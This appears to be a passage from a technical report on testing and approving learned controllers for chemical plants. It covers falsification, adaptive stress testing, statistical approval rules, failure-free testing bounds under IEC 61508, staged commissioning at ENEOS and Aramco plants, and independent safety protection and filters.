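Handwritten tests cover only the failures somebody imagined, so researchers have developed programs that search for others. Sitorus and colleagues distinguish falsification, which looks for any failure, from most-likely failure analysis, which looks for the most probable one. Estimating how often failures happen is a separate task.

Falsification looks for a run with a negative robustness value, which in signal temporal logic means that the run breaks the requirement. The basic algorithm, as Song and colleagues describe it, works as follows:

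1. Choose an input for a whole run, such as a feed temperature for each minute, within the permitted range.
2. Simulate the controller and plant with this input, and calculate the robustness.
3. If the robustness is negative, stop and report the input as a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, let an optimiser use the results so far to propose an input that may give a lower value, and return to step 2.
5. Stop without a counterexample when the budget of runs is used up.

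The optimiser needs a robustness value that falls as the plant gets closer to failure. If the only input is a slow loss of UA from fouling, a controller with integral action keeps the temperature margin at 5 K until the coolant reaches its limit, so the search gets no indication that more fouling is worse. Adding the coolant's remaining margin to the requirement would provide that indication. Even a good measure can be hard to optimise. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) notes that robustness is generally a non-smooth, non-convex function, which is why most tools rely on heuristic searches.

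Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, showed how much the search method matters. They simulated a steam condenser run by a neural network controller with internal memory. The pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a 35-second run. They compared random sampling with simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse input to escape a dead end, and tested each both alone and combined with a gradient search. The gradient search finds the moment when the run comes closest to breaking the requirement, then calculates which small changes to the steam flow would bring it closer still.

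| Search method | Attempts that found a failure | Average runs per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 of 50 | 600 |
| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 600 |
| Random sampling with gradient search | 50 of 50 | 87 |
| Simulated annealing with gradient search | 50 of 50 | 62 |

An auditor who saw only the first two rows would see 60,000 runs without a failure, even though a better search could make the same controller fail in fewer than 100. The gradient search also needed help to find a failure, because on its own, starting from three constant steam flows, it brought the pressure very close to the edge of the band but never outside it.

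In these failures, the pressure left the band by less than 0.002 on average, which would hardly matter in most plants. But the steam flow varied by only 0.25 percent either side of its normal value, so an auditor would want to repeat the search with a realistic range. The gradient method needs smooth networks, so it does not work directly on the ReLU networks that many verification tools handle.

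Song and colleagues applied four search methods to their simulated reactor, with up to 300 runs per attempt. In 100 earlier random simulations, the conventional MPC and the learned controllers had been about equally safe. Each search method found a failure in the MPC in at least 28 of 30 attempts, after an average of 36 to 57 runs. None found a failure in any of the three learned controllers. The learned controllers may have been safer, or the searches may have been unsuited to them. The steam condenser result shows that a search can repeatedly miss a failure that exists, so these results do not establish which explanation is correct.

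In tests on simulated engine fuel control, one search method found failures in two learned controllers in all 30 attempts but never in the conventional one. Another found failures in the conventional controller in 11 attempts but never in either of those two learned controllers. An auditor should therefore ask for several search methods, and first check that each can find a failure the engineers have planted.

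### Adaptive stress testing

Falsification may return a failure that would almost never happen, such as ten sensors drifting in the worst direction at the same moment. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it to find near mid-air collisions in simulations of a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. With x for the disturbance at each step and s for the state of the simulation, the search maximises

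p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(xₙ | sₙ)

among the sequences that end in a failure. A reinforcement learning program controls the disturbances and acts as an opponent to the controller. One version uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a growing tree of disturbance sequences:

1. Start a run from the initial state. At each step, choose a disturbance, favouring those that led to high scores in earlier runs and those that the search has rarely tried.
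2. From time to time, add a new disturbance. When the run reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, add that point and complete the run with random disturbances.
3. Score the run by adding the logarithm of each disturbance's probability. Add a bonus if the plant failed, or subtract the distance by which it avoided failure.
4. Update the average scores along the path and start again.
5. When the budget is used up, return the sequence with the highest score.

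The bonus for finding a failure must be large enough that any failure scores higher than a safe run. After finding a failure, the search looks for more probable ones.

A search for the most likely failure can favor a series of small disturbances over a single large shock. Suppose random disturbances to the feed are independent and normally distributed, and the reactor fails once they add up to six standard deviations within six steps. A shock of six standard deviations followed by five steps with no disturbance adds −6²/2 = −18 to the log-probability. Six disturbances of one standard deviation, all in the same direction, add 6 × (−1/2) = −3. The slow build-up is therefore e¹⁵, or about 3 million, times as likely, so the search would report it instead of the shock.

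This ranking depends on the disturbance model. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different times are independent, but a change of feed can last for days. If it does, a long push in one direction is much more likely than the model implies. The plant's overall failure probability can also be much higher than the probability of the most likely failure. If the most likely failure sequence has a probability of one in a million but 10,000 others are each half as likely, the total is about 0.5 percent.

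The method can search by controlling the simulator's random number seed, without access to its internal state, and can return to an earlier point by repeating the same sequence of seeds. An extended version runs two systems side by side and looks for the most likely failure that affects only one of them. For a plant, this could reveal disturbances that the existing PID loop handles but the learned controller does not, or that a retrained network handles worse than its predecessor.

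Results from process control are scarce. The experiments in *DEPLOY-RL* used two simulated processes and included an approval method based on adaptive stress testing. The method took about 280 runs per controller, and 9.2 percent of the controllers it approved were unsafe.

### A statistical rule for approving controllers

The *DEPLOY-RL* approval procedure starts with a deployment contract, which has four parts:

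- a probability distribution of the conditions the controller will face, with 70 percent normal operation and 30 percent stress in the experiments
- the largest acceptable share of failed scenarios, ε, set at 5 percent
- the accepted level of statistical risk, α, set at 10 percent
- a fallback controller, in this case an MPC designed to tolerate errors in its model.

The second stage searches for the boundary between conditions where the controller works and conditions where it fails. The program scores each scenario on the rate of limit violations, the severity of the worst outcomes and the recovery time, and counts a score below 0.8 as a failure. After 50 initial runs, it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score for untested conditions and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The program then simulates the condition that ranks highest on a combination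 of closeness to the predicted boundary, uncertainty, and likelihood under the contract, updates the model, and repeats. A separate network, trained on the results of 200 other controllers, predicts the risk p from a summary of this search.

The third stage is conformal calibration, which uses past prediction errors to correct new predictions. The researchers trained about 500 more controllers and ran each on new scenarios drawn from the contract. A controller counted as unsafe if it failed in more than 5 percent of them. An unsafe controller's error score was 1 − p, where p was the predicted probability that it was unsafe. A safe controller scored zero, so only underestimates of risk counted. With 500 scores, the correction q is the 451st smallest.

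In the final decision, the procedure approves the controller if p + q is at most 5 percent and rejects it if p alone is above 5 percent. Otherwise it abstains, and the fallback controller runs the plant.

The researchers tested the procedure on a simulated paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman process. The table shows averages over both. The deep ensemble, the best of the 14 baselines in the main comparison, uses disagreement between several networks as a sign of uncertainty.

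| Approval method | Unsafe controllers among those approved | Controllers approved or rejected | Runs per controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 8.6 percent | 79.8 percent | 320 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 9.2 percent | 81.4 percent | 280 |
| *DEPLOY-RL* | 4.4 percent | 88.6 percent | 152 |

The main comparison omits the closest competing method, which also searches near the boundary but does not consider which conditions the contract makes likely. That method needed 185 runs. When the researchers adjusted both methods to decide on 85 percent of controllers, the competing method's rate of unsafe approvals was 7.2 percent, compared with 4.8 percent for the paper's method. The improvement is clear but smaller than the headline figures suggest.

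The 152 runs also exclude calibration. Running each of the 500 calibration controllers on 500 scenarios, the number given as sufficient in the paper, would take another 250,000 runs. A company that approves many similar controllers could use the same calibration for all of them, but a plant with one controller would need all 250,000 runs for that one.

### What the guarantee limits

The 4.4 percent is a measured result, and the mathematical guarantee is weaker. It limits the probability that a controller is both approved and unsafe to 10 percent, but this is a share of all the controllers considered, not just the approved ones. If the procedure approves half of them, up to one in five approved controllers could be unsafe. If it approves a fifth, up to half of those could be. The 88.6 percent in the table doesn't measure how many approved controllers are safe, because it counts rejections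 as well as approvals.

If only 8 percent of a developer's controllers are unsafe, approving all of them without testing would also satisfy the 10 percent limit. An auditor therefore needs to know how many of the calibration controllers were unsafe.

The correction q can also change abruptly. Suppose 40 of the 500 calibration controllers are unsafe. At least 460 scores are then zero, so q is zero and the procedure never abstains. Now suppose 60 are unsafe and each has a predicted risk of 0.2. The 451st-smallest score, which sets q, is then 0.8, and no controller can be approved because p + 0.8 is always above 0.05. The procedure can both approve and abstain only if q is above zero but no more than 0.05, so an auditor should ask for its value.

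The guarantee assumes that the controller under review is exchangeable with the calibration controllers, meaning it could just as well have been one of them. The researchers produced the calibration controllers by combining 18 training settings with 28 random seeds. A developer who picks the best of many networks, or adjusts one by hand after seeing its test results, breaks this assumption. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over many controllers and calibration sets, so it does not give a probability for the one controller the owner wants to install.

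The contract's distribution of scenarios must also be correct. Suppose a controller never fails in normal operation but fails in 10 percent of stress scenarios. If the contract assumes stress in 30 percent of scenarios, the controller fails in 3 percent of all scenarios and counts as safe. If the real plant is under stress 60 percent of the time, the controller fails in 6 percent and is unsafe. In the experiments, the share of approved controllers that were unsafe rose from 4.4 to 7.2 percent when conditions differed from the contract by 10 percent, and to 19.4 percent when they differed by 30 percent. Repeated recalibration reduced the last figure to 9.2 percent, but someone has to notice the change and collect new data.

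A controller can also fail one scenario in 20 and still count as "safe". Within a scenario, a violation rate of 20 percent takes only 0.1 off the score, so the scenario still counts as a success unless the other two terms take off more than another 0.1. On the paper machine, a violation meant paper whose weight or moisture was too far from its target. For a reactor that can run away, the auditor should replace this score with a rule that fails any run in which the temperature exceeds 355 K.

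Abstaining can also be unsafe, so the fallback needs its own tests. In the same experiments, the type of MPC used as the fallback had an unsafe rate of 11.2 percent. Both plants were simulated, and the paper recommends checking the simulator's accuracy and running the controller in shadow mode, where it calculates commands without sending them to the plant.

An auditor can still use the boundary search to choose tests, and the contract to make the owner state the expected conditions in numbers. To judge the approval rule, the auditor should ask for a trial on controllers that were not used to develop the rule, including how many it approved and how many of those proved unsafe.

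## How much failure-free testing can show

A developer whose controller has passed its test suite usually cites hours of failure-free running as further evidence. A short calculation gives the strongest claim about the controller's failure rate that this record can support.

### The 3/n rule

If a controller fails at a constant average rate of λ failures an hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, derive this from the way control software runs, once per control step. If each of N steps fails with the same small probability p, the chance of no failure is (1 − p)^N, which is almost exactly e^(−pN).

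At a rate of 3/n, the probability of a clean record is e⁻³, or 5 percent. After n hours without failure, an engineer can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that

λ < 3/n

because at any higher rate, a record this clean would occur less than one time in 20.

The first trial at what is now the ENEOS Materials plant lasted 840 hours, according to the automation company Yokogawa (2022). If nothing failed, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.0036 an hour, or one failure in 12 days. Four years without failure, about 35,000 hours, would lower the limit to 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, or one failure in 16 months. The controller may fail far less often than this, but four years of failure-free operation would not be enough to show it.

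One failure in the same n hours raises the limit to 4.7/n. If the developers then correct the fault, the count of failure-free hours strictly starts again from zero, because a correction can introduce a new fault. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn that a bad correction can reduce reliability by any amount.

The factor of 3 applies to 95 percent confidence. It is 1.2 at 70 percent and 4.6 at 99 percent, so a developer could make the same record look almost four times better by choosing 70 percent instead of 99. Either choice has a precedent, since Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, found levels from 70 to 99.9 percent in IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of computer-based systems.

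### What the rule assumes

A bound calculated from failure-free hours holds only if the failure rate is constant. Suppose the 2 K rule controls a stirred-tank reactor whose jacket loses 1 percent of its original heat transfer each month. If the failure rate were constant, a year (8,760 hours) without failure would put the chance of a failure in the next month at 22 percent or less. But the loss reaches 13 percent by the end of that month, and at that loss the reactor reaches the 355 K limit under the 2 K rule, so a failure is certain.

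*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, accepts a constant failure rate as a first approximation if conventional safety subsystems keep the whole vehicle's rate low and steady while its networks change. In a plant, the resulting estimate would cover the controller and its protection together, so an auditor would learn little about the network alone.

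Test conditions also have to resemble those of later operation. Yokogawa's trial ran from 17 January to 21 February, so it included no summer weather. Rare modes such as start-up have to be counted separately. Showing that fewer than 10 percent of start-ups fail requires about 30 without a failure, which would take 15 years at two a year.

Finally, the limit holds only if the log records every failure. If it records only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. A thermometer that reads low can hide failures for the whole test. An operator who takes over just in time prevents an accident, but the controller has still failed. The auditor and the developer should therefore agree on what counts as a failure before the test starts.

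The log should also record the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. They found that records that do not distinguish the two can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. A plant log that reads only "switched to manual" could similarly mislead an auditor.

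### The hours a claim needs

IEC 61508 divides safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that act continuously, each level covers a tenfold range in the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The table gives the hours of failure-free testing needed to show each rate at 95 percent confidence.

| Failure rate per hour | Hours without failure | Time on one plant | Place in IEC 61508 |
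|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | Too high for any SIL |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years | Too high for any SIL |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | Upper limit of SIL 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | Upper limit of SIL 2 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | Upper limit of SIL 3 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 years | Upper limit of SIL 4 |

Together, 34 plants could collect 300,000 hours of testing in about a year, provided they all ran the same weights under similar conditions.

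Functions that act only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown, are graded by their probability of failure per demand. SIL 1 covers probabilities from 0.1 down to 0.01, and each higher level is ten times stricter. Showing that a function meets the upper limit takes about 30 demands without a failure for SIL 1 and about 30,000 for SIL 4.

Under IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, if a failure of an ordinary control system (one not built to the standard's requirements) could create a demand on a safety layer, the owner may not assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour, or about one failure in 11 years. This limit applies to a learned controller in the control layer, so its owner could not use a claim of 10⁻⁷ an hour. But the standard does not automatically allow a claim of 10⁻⁵ for every controller. Based on test hours alone, the lowest rate the owner can claim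 is about 360 times 10⁻⁵ after 840 failure-free hours, and 8.6 times 10⁻⁵ after four failure-free years.

The difference affects how reliable the protection must be. Suppose the owner accepts one runaway in 10,000 years. If the controller fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour, the protection faces a demand about every 11 years and can be allowed to fail on one in 880 demands, which is within SIL 2. If the owner can show only that the rate is no higher than 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, there could be three demands every four years, and the protection can be allowed to fail on only one in 7,500, which requires SIL 3.

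### The arguments of 1993

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that part 3 of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, although part 7 acknowledges that showing extremely high reliability this way is very difficult. Two 1993 papers had argued that doing so is infeasible.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so observing one failure would take, on average, over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

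They also examined whether finding and fixing faults could shorten the test. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 as researchers removed the first six faults. If the trend continued, reaching the target would require removing 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Redundancy has a similar problem. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each command, so that the system fails only if at least two are wrong together. If each fails with a probability of 10⁻⁵ an hour and the failures are independent, the system fails with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ an hour. But if shared errors actually occur at 10⁻⁷ an hour, a 100-year test would probably not reveal any, and engineers who assumed independence would think the system is over 300 times more reliable than it is. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions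 of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Two networks trained in the same simulator could share errors too.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by calculating how likely a system is to keep running without failure, given its record so far. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, the probability of another t hours without failure after n failure-free hours is n/(n + t). The chance of another n hours without failure is therefore only 50 percent. After 840 failure-free hours, the observer can be 95 percent sure of only the next 44.

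A developer's good track record adds less assurance than one might expect. If a method has succeeded in all n previous uses, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2) by Laplace's rule of succession. For a developer whose first ten controllers were all safe, the probability that the eleventh is safe would be about 92 percent, assuming that it resembles the others.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that better statistics cannot make up for a shortage of evidence that software is extremely reliable. One alternative is to design the plant so that it does not depend on such software. They noted that UK nuclear guidelines already barred engineers from assuming a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit, and explained that the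 limit depends on the system and on what evidence engineers can collect about it.

### Adding evidence from before the test

An auditor usually starts with some evidence, such as a proof, a good result on hidden tests, or experience with a similar controller. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the test hours, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, and nobody can justify one in that much detail.

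Salako and Muhammad (2025) describe conservative Bayesian inference in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The assessor needs to state only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then considers every distribution consistent with those beliefs and reports the least favourable result.

For example, suppose earlier evidence justifies 90 percent confidence that a controller's failure rate is at most 10⁻⁶ an hour, and the owner wants to claim a rate of at most 10⁻⁵. In the worst case, the rate is exactly 10⁻⁶ with probability 0.9 and just above 10⁻⁵ with probability 0.1. After n clean hours, the confidence in the claim is

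C = 0.9·e^(−n/10⁶) / [0.9·e^(−n/10⁶) + 0.1·e^(−n/10⁵)]

| Earlier confidence in a rate of at most 10⁻⁶ | Clean hours needed for 95 percent confidence in at most 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 327,000 (37 years) |
| 80 percent | 173,000 (20 years) |
| 90 percent | 83,000 (9.5 years) |
| 95 percent | None |

Good earlier evidence cuts the 34 years of failure-free testing to less than ten, but most of the final confidence then comes from that evidence, not from the test. If confidence starts at 90 percent, 840 failure-free hours raise it to 90.1 percent, and four failure-free years raise it to 92.5 percent. An auditor should therefore spend most of the effort checking the evidence for the initial 90 percent.

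Salako and Muhammad stress that the result is also conservative only within the chosen statistical model. The usual model treats tests as independent, but a plant's state in one hour strongly resembles its state in the hour before. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) allows for some doubt about independence. As failure-free tests accumulate, the conservative confidence then rises at first but later falls towards zero, because a long failure-free run can also come from an unreliable system whose successes cluster together. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), cautious assessors with weak prior evidence can therefore become more doubtful with every success.

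A more practical use of prior evidence is to claim less at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of a new aircraft type, whose test flights cannot justify confidence in its whole service life. Together with earlier assurance, they may justify confidence in six months of operation with a small fleet. If those months pass without failure, they support another six with a larger fleet. For a plant, this means approving the controller for a short period first and extending the approval as failure-free operation accumulates.

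### Doubt about the assumptions

An assessor may be confident in a test result without being sure that its assumptions hold. Bloomfield and colleagues provide a simple way to include this doubt. Let x be the probability that the claim "the failure probability per demand is at most y" is wrong. For a plant controller, one demand could be a disturbance that it has to handle. In the worst case, the failure probability is exactly y if the claim is right, and the system always fails if the claim is wrong. The overall probability of failure on the next demand is then at most

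(1 − x)·y + x = x + y − xy

With a doubt of x = 0.01 and a failure probability of y = 0.001, the bound is 0.011. The doubt contributes about ten times as much as the failure probability that the tests were meant to establish. Ten times as many failure-free tests would reduce y to 0.0001 but lower the bound only to 0.0101. Halving the doubt instead would lower it to 0.006.

The formula is hard to satisfy because an assessor who wants to establish a failure probability of 0.001 by claiming 0.0001 must be 99.91 percent sure of the stronger claim. The formula is also deliberately pessimistic, since it treats every demand as failing if an assumption is false, which is rarely the case. If engineers could show that the true probability is at most 100 times the claimed one, the result for x = 0.01 and y = 0.001 would be 0.002, but Bloomfield and colleagues consider such a limit harder to defend.

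Simulated hours have the same problem. A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than the plant can produce 300,000 hours in under two weeks. Butler and Finelli accepted that fast tests could in theory establish very high reliability for a slow system. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They added that the reliability one can claim is then limited by doubts about the test equipment and the program that judges each result.

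Suppose the controller handles 30,000 simulated disturbances without failing, so that y is 10⁻⁴, and the auditor has a 1 percent doubt about the simulator, so that x is 0.01. The bound is then 0.0101. After three million disturbances without a failure, it is still 0.010001. To reduce x, engineers have to take measurements on the plant.

### Unforeseen conditions and later changes

Unlike simulated hours, hours on the real plant can include conditions that nobody thought of. But rare conditions may not appear during the test. If one arises on average every 50 years, a four-year record has an 8 percent chance of including it, and even a 34-year record has only about a 50 percent chance. The record also cannot include conditions that first arise after it ends, such as feed from a supplier that does not yet exist.

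Faults that rarely cause errors can still matter when a system has many of them. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A test is unlikely to find any particular one of these faults, but a thousand of them together would cause an error about every five years.

The record also describes the plant and controller as they were during the test. If developers retrain the network every three months, no version runs for more than about 2,190 hours, so testing alone cannot show a failure rate below 0.0014 an hour. A controller that keeps learning during operation may be a new version after every update. Replacing a thermometer or changing the feed can also make earlier test hours less relevant, even if the network stays the same.

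When only the surroundings change, an auditor can still count some of the old failure-free hours. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that has driven safely through winter and now faces summer in the same city. The assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as winter evidence accumulates. The method does not yet cover changes to the car's software, so an auditor should ask which version of the weights was running during each recorded hour and count only the hours from the version the owner wants to install.

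## Commissioning in stages with independent protection

No test before deployment can include every condition the plant will produce, so engineers give a learned controller authority over the plant in stages. Before each stage begins, the owner should write down what result would stop it, because a team that has already spent a year on the project will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

| Stage | What it tests | Result that should stop it |
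|---|---|---|
| Replay: the controller reads recorded data and nobody uses its commands | Order and units of the inputs; what the controller would have done in past upsets | A command outside the permitted range, or one in the wrong direction during a past upset |
| Silent running: it reads live data beside the present controller | Live sensors, missing values and timing | Readings outside the training range, late commands, or a difference from the present controller that nobody can explain |
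| Advice: operators see each command and decide whether to apply it | Experienced operators' judgement; the plant's response to the advice they accept | Operators reject advice for a safety reason, or accept it without checking |
| Closed loop within narrow limits | Feedback between controller and plant | Growing oscillations, a command that stays at its limit, or a takeover by an operator or the fallback |
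| Wider limits | Seasons, start-ups, new feeds and other rare conditions | Any of the above, or a smaller safety margin than the simulator predicted |

Replay and silent running cannot show whether the loop is stable, because the controller's commands have no effect on the plant. In the earlier process, y(next) = 1.2y + 0.5u, operators hold y steady with u = −y, while a learned controller would apply u = −0.2y. If ordinary disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between the two commands has a standard deviation of about 0.11. Engineers could easily dismiss such a small difference as gentler control, but if the learned controller ran the plant, the deviation would grow by 10 percent a step.

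The advice stage closes the loop through an operator, so its results reflect the operator and the network together. It also works only for slow decisions. The stirred-tank reactor can run away in about 25 seconds, too fast for anyone to read each coolant command and enter it by hand, so its controller would have to go straight from silent running to a closed loop with limited authority.

Narrow limits can be dangerous on an unstable plant. If engineers restrict the coolant to between 298 and 302 K, the linearised balances show that even coolant at 298 K cannot stop a sudden temperature rise of more than about 1.5 K, so the restriction would let the reactor run away. It is safer to have a conventional controller stabilise the plant and let the network add a small correction, as in the powertrain experiments of Yonezawa and colleagues. With the 2 K rule as the conventional controller, a clean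 jacket and a correction of at most 2 K, a constant wrong correction moves the reactor by about 1.2 K. A correction that switched between its limits at the worst possible moments would move it by up to about 3.5 K, and the reactor would still stay below 355 K.

### The ENEOS Materials distillation tower

ENEOS Materials followed a similar sequence at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that belonged to JSR until April 2022. One of the plant's distillation towers purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional control had not balanced these two goals. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) summarizes a talk on the project by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, at a conference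 held by the vendor, Yokogawa.

The team first trained the controller on a simulator using Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Yokogawa (2022) states that the plant model came from design information, whereas Control Global mentions actual plant data. Both may be true, but an auditor would want to know which parameters came from which source.

Engineers then replayed past operating data to check whether control was stable and how the controller responded to problems. On live data, they also checked whether the product would meet its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the controller's instructions. If they found its behaviour hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear, they went back to training the controller.

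For the next six months, operators reviewed the controller's advice and typed the settings they accepted into the control system. At one decision every 15 minutes around the clock, they would have reviewed about 17,500. The companies' accounts don't include the number that operators rejected, which would be the most useful number from this stage.

From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller set the valves itself for 35 days (840 hours). Fixed rules limited its commands, the existing alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on unsafe actions) stayed active, and operators could return to conventional control at any time. According to Sakura, nobody had to take over and all the product met its specification. In 2022, Yokogawa itself made the slightly weaker claim that "basically, no human intervention was required".

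The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for almost a year in total. Yokogawa (2023) reports that control stayed stable through outdoor temperature swings of about 40°C and that steam use was 40 percent lower than under manual control. The plant formally adopted the controller in March 2023. According to Sakura, the controller has now run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without problems related to the model.

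All these figures come from the two companies, and Yokogawa sponsored the 2026 account. An auditor would need the logs to see what counted as a takeover or a model-related problem, and even a flawless four-year record sets only a loose upper limit on the failure rate. The tower is also a forgiving first application, because its operators had managed with one adjustment every 15 minutes and so had time to respond to a poor command. The record provides little evidence of how the controller would perform on a reactor that needs correction every few seconds.

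### Aramco's Fadhili gas plant

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several learned controllers trained with the same algorithm were running a unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The unit removes acid gases from natural gas with a liquid called amine. Engineers again trained the controllers on a simulator, checked them, and connected them to a control system that kept the plant's existing safety functions. They introduced the controllers in three phases, one part of the unit at a time. In early results, the unit used 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam and about 5 percent less power, and it needed far fewer manual interventions, but Yokogawa said a detailed evaluation was still under way.

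As at ENEOS, the Fadhili controllers were trained in a simulator and rely on existing protection. Neither Yokogawa's announcement nor the trade-press version, Engineer Live's *AI agency*, mentions a period of human review, the hours run in each phase or any criteria for stopping. Unlike the single tower, Fadhili has several learned controllers. Each new one changes the operating conditions for its neighbours, so results from the first phase may no longer hold in the third. An auditor should ask for the earlier tests to be repeated with all the controllers running, and for a test in which one of them switches off.

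Engineer Live also writes that the controllers can adapt to scenarios they were not trained on. Yokogawa's own definition adds "to a certain extent", and neither source describes a test that would show how far they can adapt.

### Protection that does not share the controller's assumptions

Sakura summed up the principle at Yokkaichi by saying that the AI "was never the only safety barrier". Extra barriers help only if they still work when the controller is wrong. Japan's November 2020 guidelines on AI in plant safety, as summarised by the Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA), distinguish two kinds of protection. An external mechanism monitors the AI's output and corrects it. A separate system, such as the interlocks and alarms shown in an FDMA diagram, keeps the plant safe independently of the AI's input, processing and output. A revision clarifies how the guidelines relate to established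 reviews such as HAZOP, according to *プラント保安分野AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改訂*, a summary from Japan's labour ministry (MHLW).

Suppose the thermometer used by the stirred-tank reactor's controller sticks at 350 K, so the coolant stays at 300 K while the reactor warms. If the safety instrumented system has its own thermometer and stops the feed at 353 K, substance A soon starts to run out. The temperature peaks at about 354.4 K and then falls, provided the feed stops at once.

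A separate thermometer is not enough if the protective action relies on the same equipment as the controller. Suppose a partial failure of the coolant pump cuts heat transfer by 30 percent while the coolant is at 300 K. The safety system again stops the feed at 353 K, but the jacket can no longer remove the heat released by the A already in the tank. The reactor passes 355 K about two seconds later and 370 K within another ten seconds. The owner would need a protective action that does not use the jacket, such as draining the tank into cold water.

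A limit on commands can depend on an assumption used to calculate it. In the proof for the reactor, coolant below 290.7 K was cold enough at a reactor temperature of 352 K, but only if the jacket was clean. An engineer who programmed 290.7 K as a safety limit would have built the simulator's UA into the protection.

The fallback controller has to work in the conditions that make the learned one unsafe. The assumption register already rules out the 2 K rule as a fallback when the jacket is fouled. The rule also relies on a thermometer, so it cannot be the response to a suspected thermometer fault unless it uses a different thermometer. For each entry in the register, an auditor can ask which protection would still work if that entry were false.

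### Safety filters tested with a wrong model

Run-time assurance adds software that checks each command during operation and replaces unsafe ones. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the usual arrangement for neural controllers, in which a decision block switches from the network to a simpler controller with lower performance but stronger evidence of safety. The decision block, like the safety supervisor of Bo and colleagues, often relies on a model that can be wrong.

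*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) tested networks that chose both a command and how long to hold it before checking the system again. Before each command took effect, a filter used a simplified model to predict the next state. If the prediction crossed a threshold, the filter replaced the network's choices with a command from a conventional feedback law and the shortest holding time.

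One test system was a simulated inverted pendulum, which falls over without constant correction. With the correct mass, the filter never intervened. The researchers then made the pendulum 30 percent lighter without changing the filter's settings. It moved faster than the filter predicted, and the filter intervened on an average of 30.48 percent of steps. The pendulum stayed stable in all 100 episodes.

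The average covers both episodes that began near upright, which needed little help, and episodes that began at larger angles, which needed the filter persistently. A conventional method that chose its holding times from the same wrong model failed at this mass. The filter probably worked despite its wrong model because each intervention also cut the holding time to 0.05 seconds, which left little time for an error to grow. An auditor should look for a margin of this kind and not assume that any filter can tolerate a 30 percent error. The test covered one trained network in simulation, and 100 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 percent.

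How often a filter acts can also indicate that an assumption is false, but not reliably. A pendulum 30 percent heavier than assumed triggered the filter on only 5 percent of steps. A simulated drone with the same errors in mass triggered it on less than 0.2 percent, about as often as with the correct mass. When Haroon and colleagues trained the pendulum network on a range of masses, the filter no longer acted for the light pendulum. That network was better, but an engineer watching the filter could not have told that the mass was wrong.

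### A safety gate on a distillation column

A filter can also check slower decisions. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) let a large language model propose new purity setpoints for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. A rule-based gate ran a copy of the simulated column 30 minutes ahead with the proposed setpoints and checked the result against nine limits. If the copy broke a limit, the gate blocked the proposal and kept the last accepted setpoints.

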